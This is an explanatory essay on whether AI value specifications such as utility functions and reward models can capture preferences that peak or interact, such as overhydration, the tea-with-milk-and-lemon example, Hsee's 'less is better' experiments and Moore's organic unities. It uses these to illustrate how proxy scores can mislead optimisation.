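# What Value Specifications Can Express: Non-Monotone and Non-Additive Preferences in AI Alignment

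## What does it mean for a value specification to be expressive?

A value specification is any formal statement of what an AI system should bring about, such as a utility function that assigns a number to every possible outcome, a reward that a program collects as it acts, or a weighted checklist for grading answers. Many specifications assume that more of a good thing is never worse (monotonicity) and that the value of a whole is the sum of its separately scored parts (additivity). These assumptions make a specification easy to write and optimise, but human values may not fit them. If they don't, a system that scores well on its specification can still produce bad results for the people who wrote it.

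A notation for value specifications is expressive to the extent that it can state different preferences. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) makes this precise for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. It compares notations by the rankings they can produce of the program's policies, which are all the ways it might behave in an environment. One notation is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can.

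Chatbots are a familiar case, and Lambert (2025) describes the basic recipe for training them in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human judgements about answers and train a second model, the reward model, on those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model by sampling its answers and rating them with the reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as a neural network that maps a request and an answer to a single number. Whatever people liked or disliked about an answer, such as its accuracy, tone or length, can affect this final step only through that number, which Lambert calls at best a proxy for the real objective.

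### From outcomes to scores

An outcome describes everything the evaluator cares about in how things turn out. *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Wellman and Doyle, 1992) requires the set of outcomes to distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and might affect. A feature is one measured aspect of an outcome. In the paper's example of a large military transport operation, the features include the monetary cost, the timeliness of the cargo and the safety of the movement. A preference order ranks the outcomes, and a utility function gives each outcome one number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

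A cup of tea can be described by two yes/no features, milk and lemon. Suppose a drinker likes tea with milk best, then tea with lemon, then plain tea, and can't stand the two together because the milk curdles. This preference is badly behaved by the standards of the opening paragraph, because lemon improves a plain cup but ruins one with milk. It is still easy to write a utility function for it, which assigns 3 to milk alone, 2 to lemon alone, 1 to plain tea, and 0 to both.

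The same trick works for any ranking of finitely many outcomes, under two conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. The order must be complete, so that for any two outcomes one is at least as good as the other. It must also be transitive: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Given both, one can line the outcomes up from worst to best, let ties share a place, and use the place numbers as scores. (With infinitely many outcomes, some complete and transitive orders have no real-valued score at all.)

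An oddly shaped preference doesn't refute utility functions. The tea drinker and the person who wants a room warm but not hot show only that the function's form can't always be a sum that increases with every feature.

Completeness and transitivity both have critics. The encyclopedia's entry questions whether an agent must be able to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Transitivity has a more practical defence, the "money pump". Someone who will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to swap C for A ends up with A again but less money, and could repeat the cycle.

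### Scores for ranking and scores for risk

The tea drinker's numbers give only a ranking, so scores of 100, 2, 1 and 0 would work as well. Decision theorists call such scores ordinal. They are enough when each choice leads to a known outcome, but not when the choice is between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two gambles, each offering even chances of two outcomes. The first gamble's outcomes have ordinal scores of 2 and 4, which average 3, and the second's have scores of 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 doesn't change the ranking of the four outcomes, but the second gamble then averages 5 and comes out ahead.

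Cardinal scores also measure how much better one outcome is than another. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derived such scores from preferences over lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between the other two cities, and vary the odds until she doesn't care which she gets. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so scores of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would mean the same.

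This procedure assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a person's preferences over lotteries fit that rule exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B in a larger lottery, and changing nothing else, never makes that lottery worse.

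Continuity implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. That can look absurd, but people do cross the street to pick up a dropped ten-dollar bill, to use the encyclopedia's example. Independence has a better-known problem, which the economist Maurice Allais raised in the 1950s. One version uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. But when tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing instead of $2,400 under both options, many of the same people switch to the riskier one. No utility function over the money prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility.

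The four axioms place no condition on how preferences depend on the features of an outcome, so the tea drinker can satisfy all of them. Independence does impose a kind of additivity, but it applies across the possible outcomes of a lottery. Each outcome contributes its own term to the lottery's value, regardless of what the other outcomes are. Within a single outcome, milk and lemon can interact to any degree.

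### Monotone and additive functions

Write an outcome as a list of feature values, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, with each feature counted so that higher is supposed to be better. A utility function $u$ is monotone if

$$x_i \le y_i \text{ for every } i \quad \Rightarrow \quad u(x) \le u(y),$$

so that raising a feature while the others stay fixed never lowers the score. It is additive if it has the form

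$$u(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n),$$

where each term depends on one feature only. A weighted sum, $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, is the simplest case.

A function can be monotone without being additive, and vice versa. If shoes are only useful in pairs, the value of a stock of left and right shoes is the smaller of the two counts. That value never falls when a shoe is added, but it isn't the sum of a value for the left shoes and a value for the right shoes. A room's score might be the sum of a term for quiet and a term for warmth that peaks at 21°C. That score is additive but not monotone, because it falls as the room warms past 21°C.

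A sum of separate terms can't represent the interaction between features. With two yes/no features, the interaction is a single number, $u(\text{both}) - u(\text{milk}) - u(\text{lemon}) + u(\text{plain})$. This number is zero for any additive function, but for the tea drinker it is 0 − 3 − 2 + 1 = −4.

The difference between ordinal and cardinal scores also matters here, because rescaling a score without changing the ranking always preserves monotonicity but can change whether the score is additive. Suppose a farmer values a rectangular field by its area, length times width. The logarithm of the area ranks all fields the same way, and it is a sum, the logarithm of the length plus the logarithm of the width. The farmer's preferences are therefore additive if only the ranking counts, but not once there is risk. A farmer who values area would take an even chance of 1 or 100 hectares over a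 certain 25, because the gamble averages 50.5. Scored by logarithm (base 10), the gamble averages 1 and the certain field about 1.4, so the farmer would take the certain field instead. Tests for additivity accordingly differ between rankings and gambles. No rescaling makes the tea drinker's preferences additive, even without risk, because in a sum lemon would have to change the score in the same direction in every cup.

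### The same value under different features

Whether a function is monotone or additive depends on the features used to describe its inputs. Suppose a person's comfort is $-|t - 21|$, where $t$ is the room's temperature in degrees Celsius. Comfort rises as the room warms to 21°C and falls as it warms further, so it isn't monotone in temperature. But if we describe the room by its distance from 21°C and count a smaller distance as better, comfort is monotone in that feature, even though the person's preferences are the same.

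The additivity restriction can be overcome in the same way, by adding a third feature to the tea, "milk and lemon both present". Every cup starts with 1 point, then gets 2 for milk, 1 for lemon and −4 for both present. The totals are 3, 2, 1 and 0, as before. *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) proves that every utility function over a finite set of yes/no features is a weighted sum, provided that conjunctions such as "p and q are both true" may count as features. The weight of each combination is its utility minus the weights of all the smaller combinations inside it.

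In the extreme case, one could take the utility itself as the only feature. Every specification would then be trivially monotone and additive, so the question of whether values have those properties might seem empty.

What a value specification can express depends on someone supplying the right features. A designer who enters "distance from 21°C" already knows that the occupants have a set point, a level from which both less and more are worse, and knows where it lies. If the occupants put on coats, the feature is wrong. If a designer has only a thermometer and the rule "warmer is better", nothing in the formula shows that anything is missing. Wellman and Doyle leave the choice of features out of their method for combining utilities, but they rightly call it a critical step.

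Including every combination of features in case it matters doesn't solve the problem either. With twenty yes/no features, an additive function needs 20 weights and a constant, while a function that includes every conjunction needs 1,048,576 weights, including the constant. Someone must find those weights, from human judgements or otherwise, and a machine must then search for the best outcome under them. Uckelman and colleagues show that the difficulty of this search depends on the notation. Checking whether any alternative exceeds a given utility level takes time proportional to the size of the specification in the easiest notations. In the hardest it is NP-complete, which means that no one knows a method that stays fast on all large cases. For this reason, they regard surplus expressivity as often undesirable.

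Philosophers do something similar when they redescribe options. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, and ends up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. John Broome argues that if the comparison changes how the buyer sees a car, the car's description should include the comparison. This restores transitivity but makes the list of options longer. So "these values are additive" is a substantive claim only about features named in advance, and it may well be false for the features a system can actually measure.

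### Three choices in any specification

Whoever writes a value specification chooses the features, the aggregation rule and the thing scored, whether or not they notice the choice.

The aggregation rule is the formula that combines several scores into one. Uckelman and colleagues add up the weights of the goals that an alternative satisfies, but they also mention taking the maximum instead, or ranking alternatives by the most important goal that each one violates. Changing the rule can change the ranking even when the scores stay the same. Suppose one answer scores 9 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, and another scores 5 for each. The first answer ranks higher by the sum, 11 to 10, but lower by the minimum, 2 to 5. This is because a sum allows compensation, where success on some criteria makes up for failure on another, and a minimum doesn't.

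Scores spread over time also need a rule for combining them. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7, or a sequence of rewards such as 2, −1, 0, 4, has meaning only through the preferences it refers to, and that the way rewards combine is a separate commitment. That sequence beats four rewards of 1 if rewards are added up (5 against 4), but loses if sequences are judged by their lowest reward (−1 against 1).

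The remaining choice is what to assign the number to. A Markov reward is assigned to a single step and depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A score can also be assigned to a whole history, a lottery over histories, or a set. Scoring sets matters when someone asks for five possible names for a boat, because scoring each name separately would give top marks to five copies of the best name, which would not meet the request. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 notations for goals, which differ partly in whether they assign numbers to steps, full histories, lotteries over histories or entire policies. They also point out that when the outcomes are full histories, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives a utility for each history if the preferences satisfy its axioms. Breaking that utility into a reward for each step requires a further assumption, which many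 systems for learning rewards from people have made without stating it.

A specification that scores only single steps can sometimes express more if the state includes more features. Suppose a cleaning robot should earn a point the first time it enters each room. A reward that depends only on the robot's position and movement is the same for a first visit and a tenth. If the state also records which rooms the robot has already entered, a reward for each step can count only first visits. With ten rooms, that record alone has 1,024 possible values.

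## Can more of a good thing be worse?

For most of a hot race, another cup of water helps a runner. But marathon runners have died from drinking too much, because the excess water diluted the sodium in their blood. A score that never falls as water intake rises would rank a fatal amount at least as high as a healthy one.

Cases like this are easy to confuse with two milder patterns, in which another unit adds less benefit or none but never does harm.

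### Diminishing returns, satiation and peaks

With diminishing returns, each further unit adds less than the one before, but it always adds something. Money is the usual example, since $1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. A simple formula is $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$.

With satiation, units beyond some level $k$ add nothing, as in $u(x) = \min(x, k)$. A host with four guests has no use for a fifth chair. With a peak, units beyond the set point $s$ reduce utility, as in $u(x) = s - |x - s|$. Body temperature, blood sugar and sleep roughly follow this pattern. The table compares the three formulas, with $k$ and $s$ both equal to 4.

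| Amount | Diminishing returns | Satiation | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | −8 |

Only the last column is non-monotone. Satiation and the peak give identical scores up to 4, so someone who has only observed people with too little can't tell whether more would eventually be useless or harmful.

That difference matters a great deal once a system maximises the score. Under satiation, 4 chairs and 16 chairs score the same, so excess carries no penalty and any risk of falling short is a reason to overshoot. Suppose four guests are coming and each chair has a 10% chance of arriving broken. Ordering four chairs seats 3.6 guests on average, ordering five seats 3.91, and ordering six seats 3.98, with each further chair adding a little more. Under the peaked score, where a surplus chair counts against the total, ordering a fifth chair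 lowers the average score from 3.6 to 3.32.

Diminishing returns are a common default, but they don't always hold. For example, the last piece of a jigsaw puzzle is worth more than the tenth. Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020) show that an extra unit of an attribute can add more value at the high end of its range than at the low end.

### Peaks in ethics, psychology and economics

Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that both too much and too little food or exercise ruin health, and he treated the virtues of character in the same way. Courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and generosity between stinginess and wastefulness. He added that nobody can have too much courage, because courage is a middle degree of confidence but an extreme of goodness. In the terms of the previous section, he redescribed the feature so that more of it is always better. But an observer can count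 a soldier's risks much more easily than she can measure his courage, and the value still peaks at an intermediate number of risks.

The psychologist Clyde Coombs and the mathematician George Avrunin proposed in 1977 that peaks are so common because good things satiate and bad things escalate. Suppose the pleasure of a beach holiday totals 10, 18, 24 and 28 after one, two, three and four days, while the boredom and expense total 1, 4, 9 and 16. Each extra day adds less pleasure and more boredom and expense than the day before. The difference between the totals is 9, 14, 15 and 12, so the best holiday lasts three days.

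Economists call a preference single-peaked when the options lie along a line, one of them is best, and the others get worse the farther they are from it on either side. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that when all voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, the median voter's favourite option loses to no other in a head-to-head majority vote. If five housemates want the heating at 17, 18, 20, 21 and 23°C, for example, 20°C beats every other temperature. If they all preferred more heat to less, they would all vote for the highest setting.

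### Free disposal

Many economic models nevertheless assume that more is never worse. The usual defence is free disposal, the assumption that people can throw away a surplus at no cost. Let $v(z)$ be the value of using exactly $z$ units. Someone who has $x$ units can use any amount up to $x$, so having them is worth

$$V(x) = \max_{0 \le z \le x} v(z).$$

$V$ can't fall as $x$ rises, because a larger stock only adds choices. If $v$ has a peak, $V$ matches $v$ up to the peak and then stays flat, so free disposal turns the peak into satiation. In the table above, 16 units would be worth 4 instead of −8, since the owner would use four and discard twelve.

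This is a good argument for many goods, but it assumes that disposal is free. If discarding a unit subtracts half a point, the 16 units are worth −2, less than a single unit. Something like this happened to oil in April 2020, when storage was nearly full and the price of one US futures contract fell below zero, so sellers paid buyers to take the oil.

Disposal can also be psychologically difficult. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated a 1996 study of why people avoid waste and reproduced the original result in two of three scenarios. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice. A guest who feels obliged to finish a very large plate of food doesn't have free disposal, even if there is a bin nearby.

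Other goods can't be disposed of at all. Someone who has swallowed an overdose can't return the excess, and a viewer who has heard the ending of a film can't choose to forget it. A pupil who is told that all her essays are brilliant can't discard the surplus praise, because she can't tell which praise is surplus. Unwanted attention is similar, because asking an overattentive waiter to stay away adds another interruption.

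Whether disposal is free also depends on who controls how much is consumed. A hospital patient with a full jug by the bed can leave the water she doesn't want, but a patient on a drip can't. A monotone score for a care robot therefore does little harm if it counts the water within the patient's reach, but is dangerous if it counts the water that enters her body. A chatbot's answer is somewhere in between, since readers can skip surplus paragraphs but usually have to read some of them to recognize them as surplus.

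### Are the harms of excess only side effects?

A defender of monotonicity can also point out that the definition holds the other features fixed. On this view, a fourth day at the beach is still pleasant in itself, and the harm comes from boredom and expense, which are separate features and should have their own terms. With those terms added, the score rises with pleasure and falls with boredom and expense, and no peak remains.

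One can test this reply by blocking the side effect and checking whether the peak moves. Two hours of strong sun may be too much for someone because she burns. If she would happily stay for four hours with sunscreen on, the reply is right about sunshine.

The side-effects reply is wrong about salt in soup. Too much salt may also be bad for the heart, but even a harmless salt would ruin the soup past a certain amount. The defender can't treat the taste as a separate side effect, because taste is what the cook wanted to score, and more salt was good only because it improved the taste. The same is true of the volume of music and the length of a joke, so in all these cases the side-effects reply is just another redescription.

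Even where the reply is correct, it gives little comfort to anyone writing a specification. The designer has to list every side effect and measure each of them, and a system that maximises the score will push the measured good as far as the unlisted harms allow. A peak on the measured feature is cruder, but it also limits harms that nobody thought to list, provided it is in roughly the right place. A rule of "about two hours of sun" protects people from burns even if its author has never heard of skin cancer. (It also sends people with sunscreen indoors too early.)

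### Set points that move

Aristotle observed that the right amount of something can depend on the person. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, he wrote, it doesn't follow that a trainer should prescribe six, because six pounds may be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner.

In a formula, the set point becomes a function of the context $c$:

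$$u(x, c) = -|x - s(c)|.$$

Suppose office workers are most comfortable at 21°C and people exercising at 16°C. If a building's control system scores every room by how close it is to 21°C, a gym at 21°C gets a perfect score even though it is five degrees too warm for everyone exercising there. Changing the target to the average, 18.5°C, would leave both groups 2.5 degrees from the temperature they want.

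Leaving out the context can also hide the shape of the preference. People like tea hot and lemonade cold. If a researcher pools their ratings by temperature and forgets to record the drink, the ratings will have one peak at hot, another at cold, and a dip at lukewarm, even though each drink's ratings have only one peak. She might wrongly conclude that preferences about temperature are bizarre.

Some set points depend on what a person has already had. The right size for dinner depends on lunch, and people who eat less salt for a few months come to prefer less salty food. A score for such goods must account for past consumption. This dependence also gives a powerful system a second way to succeed: moving the set point $s$ towards $x$. A caterer whose food is too salty can use less salt, or can keep serving the same food until customers get used to it.

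### The "less is better" experiments

So far the harm has come from an excess that was hard to get rid of. In *Less Is Better*, the psychologist Christopher Hsee (1998) found people valuing less above more even when they could have thrown the surplus away. He asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware at a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The other had the same 24 pieces, plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. The larger set thus had 31 intact pieces, and a buyer could throw away the nine broken ones.

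Some students saw only one set and named the most they would pay for it. Others saw both sets together and named a price for each. Hsee ran two similar studies with ice cream. In one, a vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so that the smaller serving rose above the rim. The other study replaced the measurements with life-size drawings. These were the average prices:

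| | Larger, alone | Smaller, alone | Larger, side by side | Smaller, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinnerware | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |
| Ice cream, with measurements | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, drawings only | $1.80 | $2.23 | $2.02 | $1.81 |

In all three, people offered more for the smaller option when they saw only one of the two, and more for the larger when they saw both. In a further study, students who imagined getting a $45 scarf as a gift, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, rated the giver's generosity at 5.63 out of 6. Those who imagined a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500, rated it at 5.00.

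Hsee's explanation is that people who judge one thing alone rely on whatever they can judge without a comparison. Few shoppers know whether 31 pieces is a lot, but they can tell that broken saucers are bad. When they see both sets together, they can easily compare the counts. Hsee's earlier work had used two applicants for a programming job. One had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 2.5 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and averaged 4.9. Among people who saw only one applicant, those who saw the one with better grades offered more, presumably because those who saw the other had no idea whether 70 programs was a lot.

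People may judge a bundle by the average quality of the things in it, which would produce the same pattern. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, which models how people choose among several options, describes a car that becomes less attractive when it comes with an unappealing branded umbrella. The small dinnerware set is 100% intact and the large one 77.5%, so the large set has a higher total quality but a lower average.

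### Does the effect replicate?

The part of the finding about isolated judgements replicates well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, ran the gift study with 7,646 people. The scarf again scored higher than the coat, 5.50 to 4.61. The difference was 0.78 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.69 in the original.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the gift, dinnerware and ice-cream studies with 403 participants. Participants who judged only one dinnerware set still valued the smaller set more, by 0.76 standard deviations compared with 0.97 in Hsee's study. The ice-cream effect shrank from 0.74 to 0.32.

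The evidence for the reversal is weaker. Participants who saw both dinnerware sets preferred the larger one by only 0.09 on a comparable scale, with a margin of error that included zero. *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a 2025 replication, found a similar pattern for the two programmers, with a clear difference when they were judged separately (0.47) and almost none when they were judged side by side (0.05). A 2025 SIPS talk about the dinnerware replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, suggested that the proposed mechanism may be wrong, because the surprising result from separate judgments replicated better than the obvious result from side-by-side judgments.

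That may be a little harsh, since the larger set's extra intact pieces are six cups and one saucer, which a shopper could reasonably think worthless. Free disposal only requires the larger set to be worth at least as much as the smaller one, so it allows them to be worth the same. But it can't explain why a shopper who sees the larger set alone offers nine dollars less.

### A value or an error?

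If the lower price for the larger set reflects what people really value, then value can fall as the number of intact plates rises. If the price is an error, value may still be monotone, and only people's judgement of it rises and then falls.

The best evidence that preferring the smaller bundle is an error comes from a market with real money. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?* (Alevy, List and Adamowicz, 2010) reports auctions of old baseball cards to visitors at a card show in Florida. One bundle had ten good cards, with a catalogue value of about $15. The other had the same ten plus three cards in poor condition, with a catalogue value of about $18. The auction rules made it best for each person to bid what the bundle was worth to them. Ordinary visitors who saw only one bundle bid more for the ten cards, while those who saw both bid more for the thirteen. The preference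 for the smaller bundle was weaker among professional dealers. Because experience and direct comparison both reduced this preference, it looks more like a mistake than a considered judgment.

People may instead be making a sensible inference from the three bad cards that the other ten are worse than they look, just as a buyer might infer from a free umbrella that a car is hard to sell. John List had tested this in an earlier version of the auction, where bidders could see an independent company's grade for every card. With the quality known, the thirteen cards should have fetched the same price whether or not the ten-card bundle lay next to them. They fetched more when it did, so inference may contribute to the effect, but it isn't the whole explanation.

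There is also a case for the isolated judgement, since, as Hsee points out, people usually consume things one at a time. Someone enjoying an overfilled cup of ice cream isn't thinking about a larger cup she didn't buy, so her isolated judgement may predict her enjoyment better than a comparison would. Hsee imagines a novelist who asks a critic to choose between two versions of a book. The critic reads both, but each future reader will read only the chosen one, and might have liked the rejected version more.

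Often neither option is plainly better. In a study from *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, participants who saw two students selling candy for a fundraiser were more likely to buy from the one farther from the goal (5.90 versus 4.73). Participants who saw only one student were somewhat more likely to buy if the student was close to the goal (5.78 versus 5.33). Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments don't settle whether either way of judging is reliable.

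The lower prices people gave for the larger sets of plates and baseball cards seem to be errors, since the extra items can be thrown away and almost nobody would defend the lower price after seeing both options. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that values have peaks, and water, salt and unwanted attention are much better examples.

### Ratings and comparisons

The experiments do matter for how developers collect human judgements. A person who rates one chatbot answer at a time is like the shopper who sees only one dinnerware set. Suppose one answer gives four clear steps for fixing a bicycle, and another gives the same four steps plus two correct but clumsy tips. Raters who each see only one answer might well give the longer one a lower mark, and a reward model trained on those marks would learn to give higher scores to answers that leave out useful material.

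Asking people to compare the two answers directly should reduce this problem. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* cites earlier studies in which people who judged options side by side took longer, compared more attributes and relied less on feeling. But a comparison can also draw attention to differences that a user who sees only one answer would never notice. A rater who sees both answers can tell at once which has more tips, whereas the user may mostly notice that her answer is clumsy.

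Developers could use both methods on pairs in which one answer contains all of the other plus extra material. If people prefer the shorter answer both in isolation and side by side, the extra material is probably doing harm, and the score should have a peak. If they prefer it only in isolation, a peak in the ratings may come from the rating method, and developers should check how well each answer works for users before building the peak into the specification.

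## Is the value of a whole the sum of the values of its parts?

A family choosing where to live might score each town on schools, rent and commuting for each family member and each year they expect to stay, then add up the scores. If they don't know how a town will change, they can weight each possibility by its probability. They are then summing value over features, people, times and possible futures. Much philosophy and economics relies on the same four sums, but critics object that splitting a value into parts and adding them up misdescribes what people care about.

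Defenders of adding usually reply that theorems support two of the four sums. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms justify the sum over possible futures, and a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi justifies the sum over persons. Neither supports adding up features or moments. The drinker who hates milk and lemon together can satisfy all four axioms, so some defenders are wrong to claim that anyone who doesn't add must have incoherent preferences. An argument against one sum may therefore not apply to the others.

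### Organic unities

The classic argument against adding up features comes from "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the first chapter of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore thought that seeing a beautiful object has great intrinsic value, meaning value apart from its effects. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. Consciousness alone can't supply the rest, because being conscious of something dull is worth very little. So the value must come from the combination. Moore called a whole "organic" if its intrinsic value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

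Not everyone shares Moore's judgement about beauty, but his example of malicious pleasure is harder to dismiss. Suppose one person suffers and another enjoys watching. Pleasure is good and suffering is bad, so if we simply add their values, the onlooker's enjoyment makes the situation a little better. But as Heathwood points out in *Organic Unities* (2013), the combination seems at least as bad as the suffering alone.

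Suppose an onlooker enjoys someone's suffering. The suffering is worth −10, a pleasure as large as the onlooker's is ordinarily worth 3, and the combination is worth −12. Moore held that a part keeps its own value wherever it occurs, so he would count the pleasure as 3 and add an interaction of −5. Kant held that happiness is good only in someone with a good will, so a Kantian could say that this pleasure is worth −2, not 3. Both views give a total of −12. A program that adds 3 points for any pleasure would give −7, which is wrong on both views and better than the −10 it would give if the onlooker felt no pleasure.

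In milder, everyday cases, clashing shoes can ruin a good outfit, and a guest can ruin a party for a woman by flirting with her persistently when she isn't interested. Critics of adding up values also point out that good things can multiply each other's value, as when someone shares a profound experience with a partner.

Some of these cases are compatible with addition, because a flaw can spoil an evening by being very bad. If the unwelcome guest lowers the value of any party by 50 points, a party worth 60 falls to 10. The guest interacts with the rest of the party only if the loss depends on it, for example if the same guest reduces a party worth 60 to 10 but one worth 20 to 3. The shoes are the best example of an interaction, because the same pair would improve a different outfit.

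### The additive fallacy

Moral philosophers often assume additivity without noticing when they argue from pairs of cases. In a famous pair by James Rachels, two men each stand to inherit a fortune if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already face down in the water and watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones behaves no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die.

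Another pair of cases, from Fiona Woollard's overview *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, seems to prove the opposite. A mountain rescuer is driving two dying patients to hospital when she sees a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. She may drive on, although Charlie will die, because both patients would die if she stopped. In the other version, the boulder blocks the road, and she can reach the hospital only by pushing it onto Charlie. Most people think she may not do that, though in both versions one person would die and two would be saved.

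Let $d$ be the amount by which doing a harm is worse than allowing it. If the moral status of an act is a sum of separate factors, $d$ must be the same in every case. But the cousins case suggests that $d$ is zero, and the boulder case suggests that it is greater than zero. In *The additive fallacy*, Shelly Kagan (1988) blamed this conflict on the assumption that a factor which matters in one case must make the same difference in every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he also asked why the factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way.

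The conflict between the pairs doesn't quite refute addition, because one of the two intuitions could be wrong. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, argues that at least one of the intuitions in a similar conflict must be mistaken. Here, the intuition about the cousins seems more likely to be wrong. Woollard quotes Richard Trammell's remark that nobody can tell two wines apart after mixing both with green persimmon juice, even though the wines are different. Similarly, Smith and Jones are both so wicked that we could easily miss a real difference between them.

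Kant's view of happiness is a better counterexample. He thought that happiness makes an outcome better if the person is virtuous but worse if the person is vicious. We can't explain away this reversal as an insensitive intuition. We can reject Kant's judgement and think that happiness makes the outcome better even if the person is vicious. But anyone who accepts his judgement can't score virtue and happiness separately and add the results.

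### Do interactions disappear when the parts are fully described?

A defender of addition can reply that Moore and Kant divided things into the wrong parts. Michael Zimmerman, whose view Heathwood describes, holds that "being pleased" is not specific enough to have a value, and that only a more specific state has one, such as "being pleased by a friend's success" or "being pleased by a stranger's pain". If so, malicious pleasure has no good part, and it is simply a second bad thing to add to the suffering.

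Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows that this reply is available for any finite set of wholes. Whatever values we give the wholes, we can find parts whose values add up to them. In the Kantian case, Brown gives the four possible people values of 6, 4, 2 and 0. His parts are statements true of a person, and each of the smallest statements rules out exactly one of the four possibilities. Solving his equations gives the following values.

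| Person | Value of the whole | The one statement that is false of this person | Value of that statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | "vicious or unhappy" | −2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | "vicious or happy" | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | "virtuous or happy" | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | "virtuous or unhappy" | 4 |

Each person's value is the sum of the values of the three statements that are true of them. For the virtuous and happy person, that is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. Brown also explains why simply adding the value of virtue to the value of happiness fails. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both imply "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts this shared part twice.

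The reply succeeds completely as mathematics, but it requires someone to know first what the wholes are worth, as did the extra feature for milk and lemon together. Nobody could work out by reflection that "virtuous or unhappy" is worth 4, since the phrase covers both a virtuous, happy person and a vicious, unhappy one. Brown accepts this. He claims only that a suitable sum exists, and he finds it very implausible that the values of such parts explain the values of the wholes.

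He also argues that additivity matters only when parts can exist on their own. A gallery could cut a painting in half and hang the halves separately. If the painting is good because its halves contrast, the sum of their separate values leaves out the value of that contrast. By contrast, nobody can be "virtuous or unhappy" without being one of the three more specific kinds of person, so no practical decision depends on what that statement is worth by itself.

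Someone writing a specification can reasonably test a redescription by asking whether a person could score the new part without looking at the rest. "Being pleased by a stranger's pain" passes, because it is a complete state of mind that a person can judge bad without knowing anything else about the day. This redescription removes the interaction. "Shoes that match the outfit" fails, because a judge has to see the outfit, so the value of the shoes still depends on the other parts.

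### Moments in a life

Value holism is the view that how much a part contributes to the value of a whole depends on how it relates to the rest of that whole. *Value Holism* (Chappell 2011) defends this view for the moments in a life and, separately, for the lives in a population.

One of Chappell's examples is a 25-year-old who can either die at 75 or take an even gamble between living to 125 and dying at once. Both options give her fifty more years on average, so if every year is equally good, a sum over years makes them tie. Chappell thinks she should take the certain fifty years, because another century of life isn't worth twice as much as another half-century. The opposite can hold for short lives. Someone with one year left might reasonably risk instant death for less than a one-in-twenty chance of twenty more years, if those years would let him raise a family.

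Transforming the moments' values before adding them does not avoid the problem. The philosopher Dan Halliday suggested to Chappell that one might add up their square roots, but equally good years would still get equal numbers, so a hundred of them would total exactly twice as much as fifty. Chappell objects more generally that how much it matters to have a child may depend on whether you already have one, and no transformation of a moment taken in isolation can reflect that.

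This objection is right, but the longevity example alone doesn't establish it, because an additive function can use a different term for each moment. A year at age 90 could count for half as much as a year at age 30, and the certain fifty years would then have the higher value. Age weights could also explain why many people would rather start miserable and die happy than the reverse, but only if later years counted for more.

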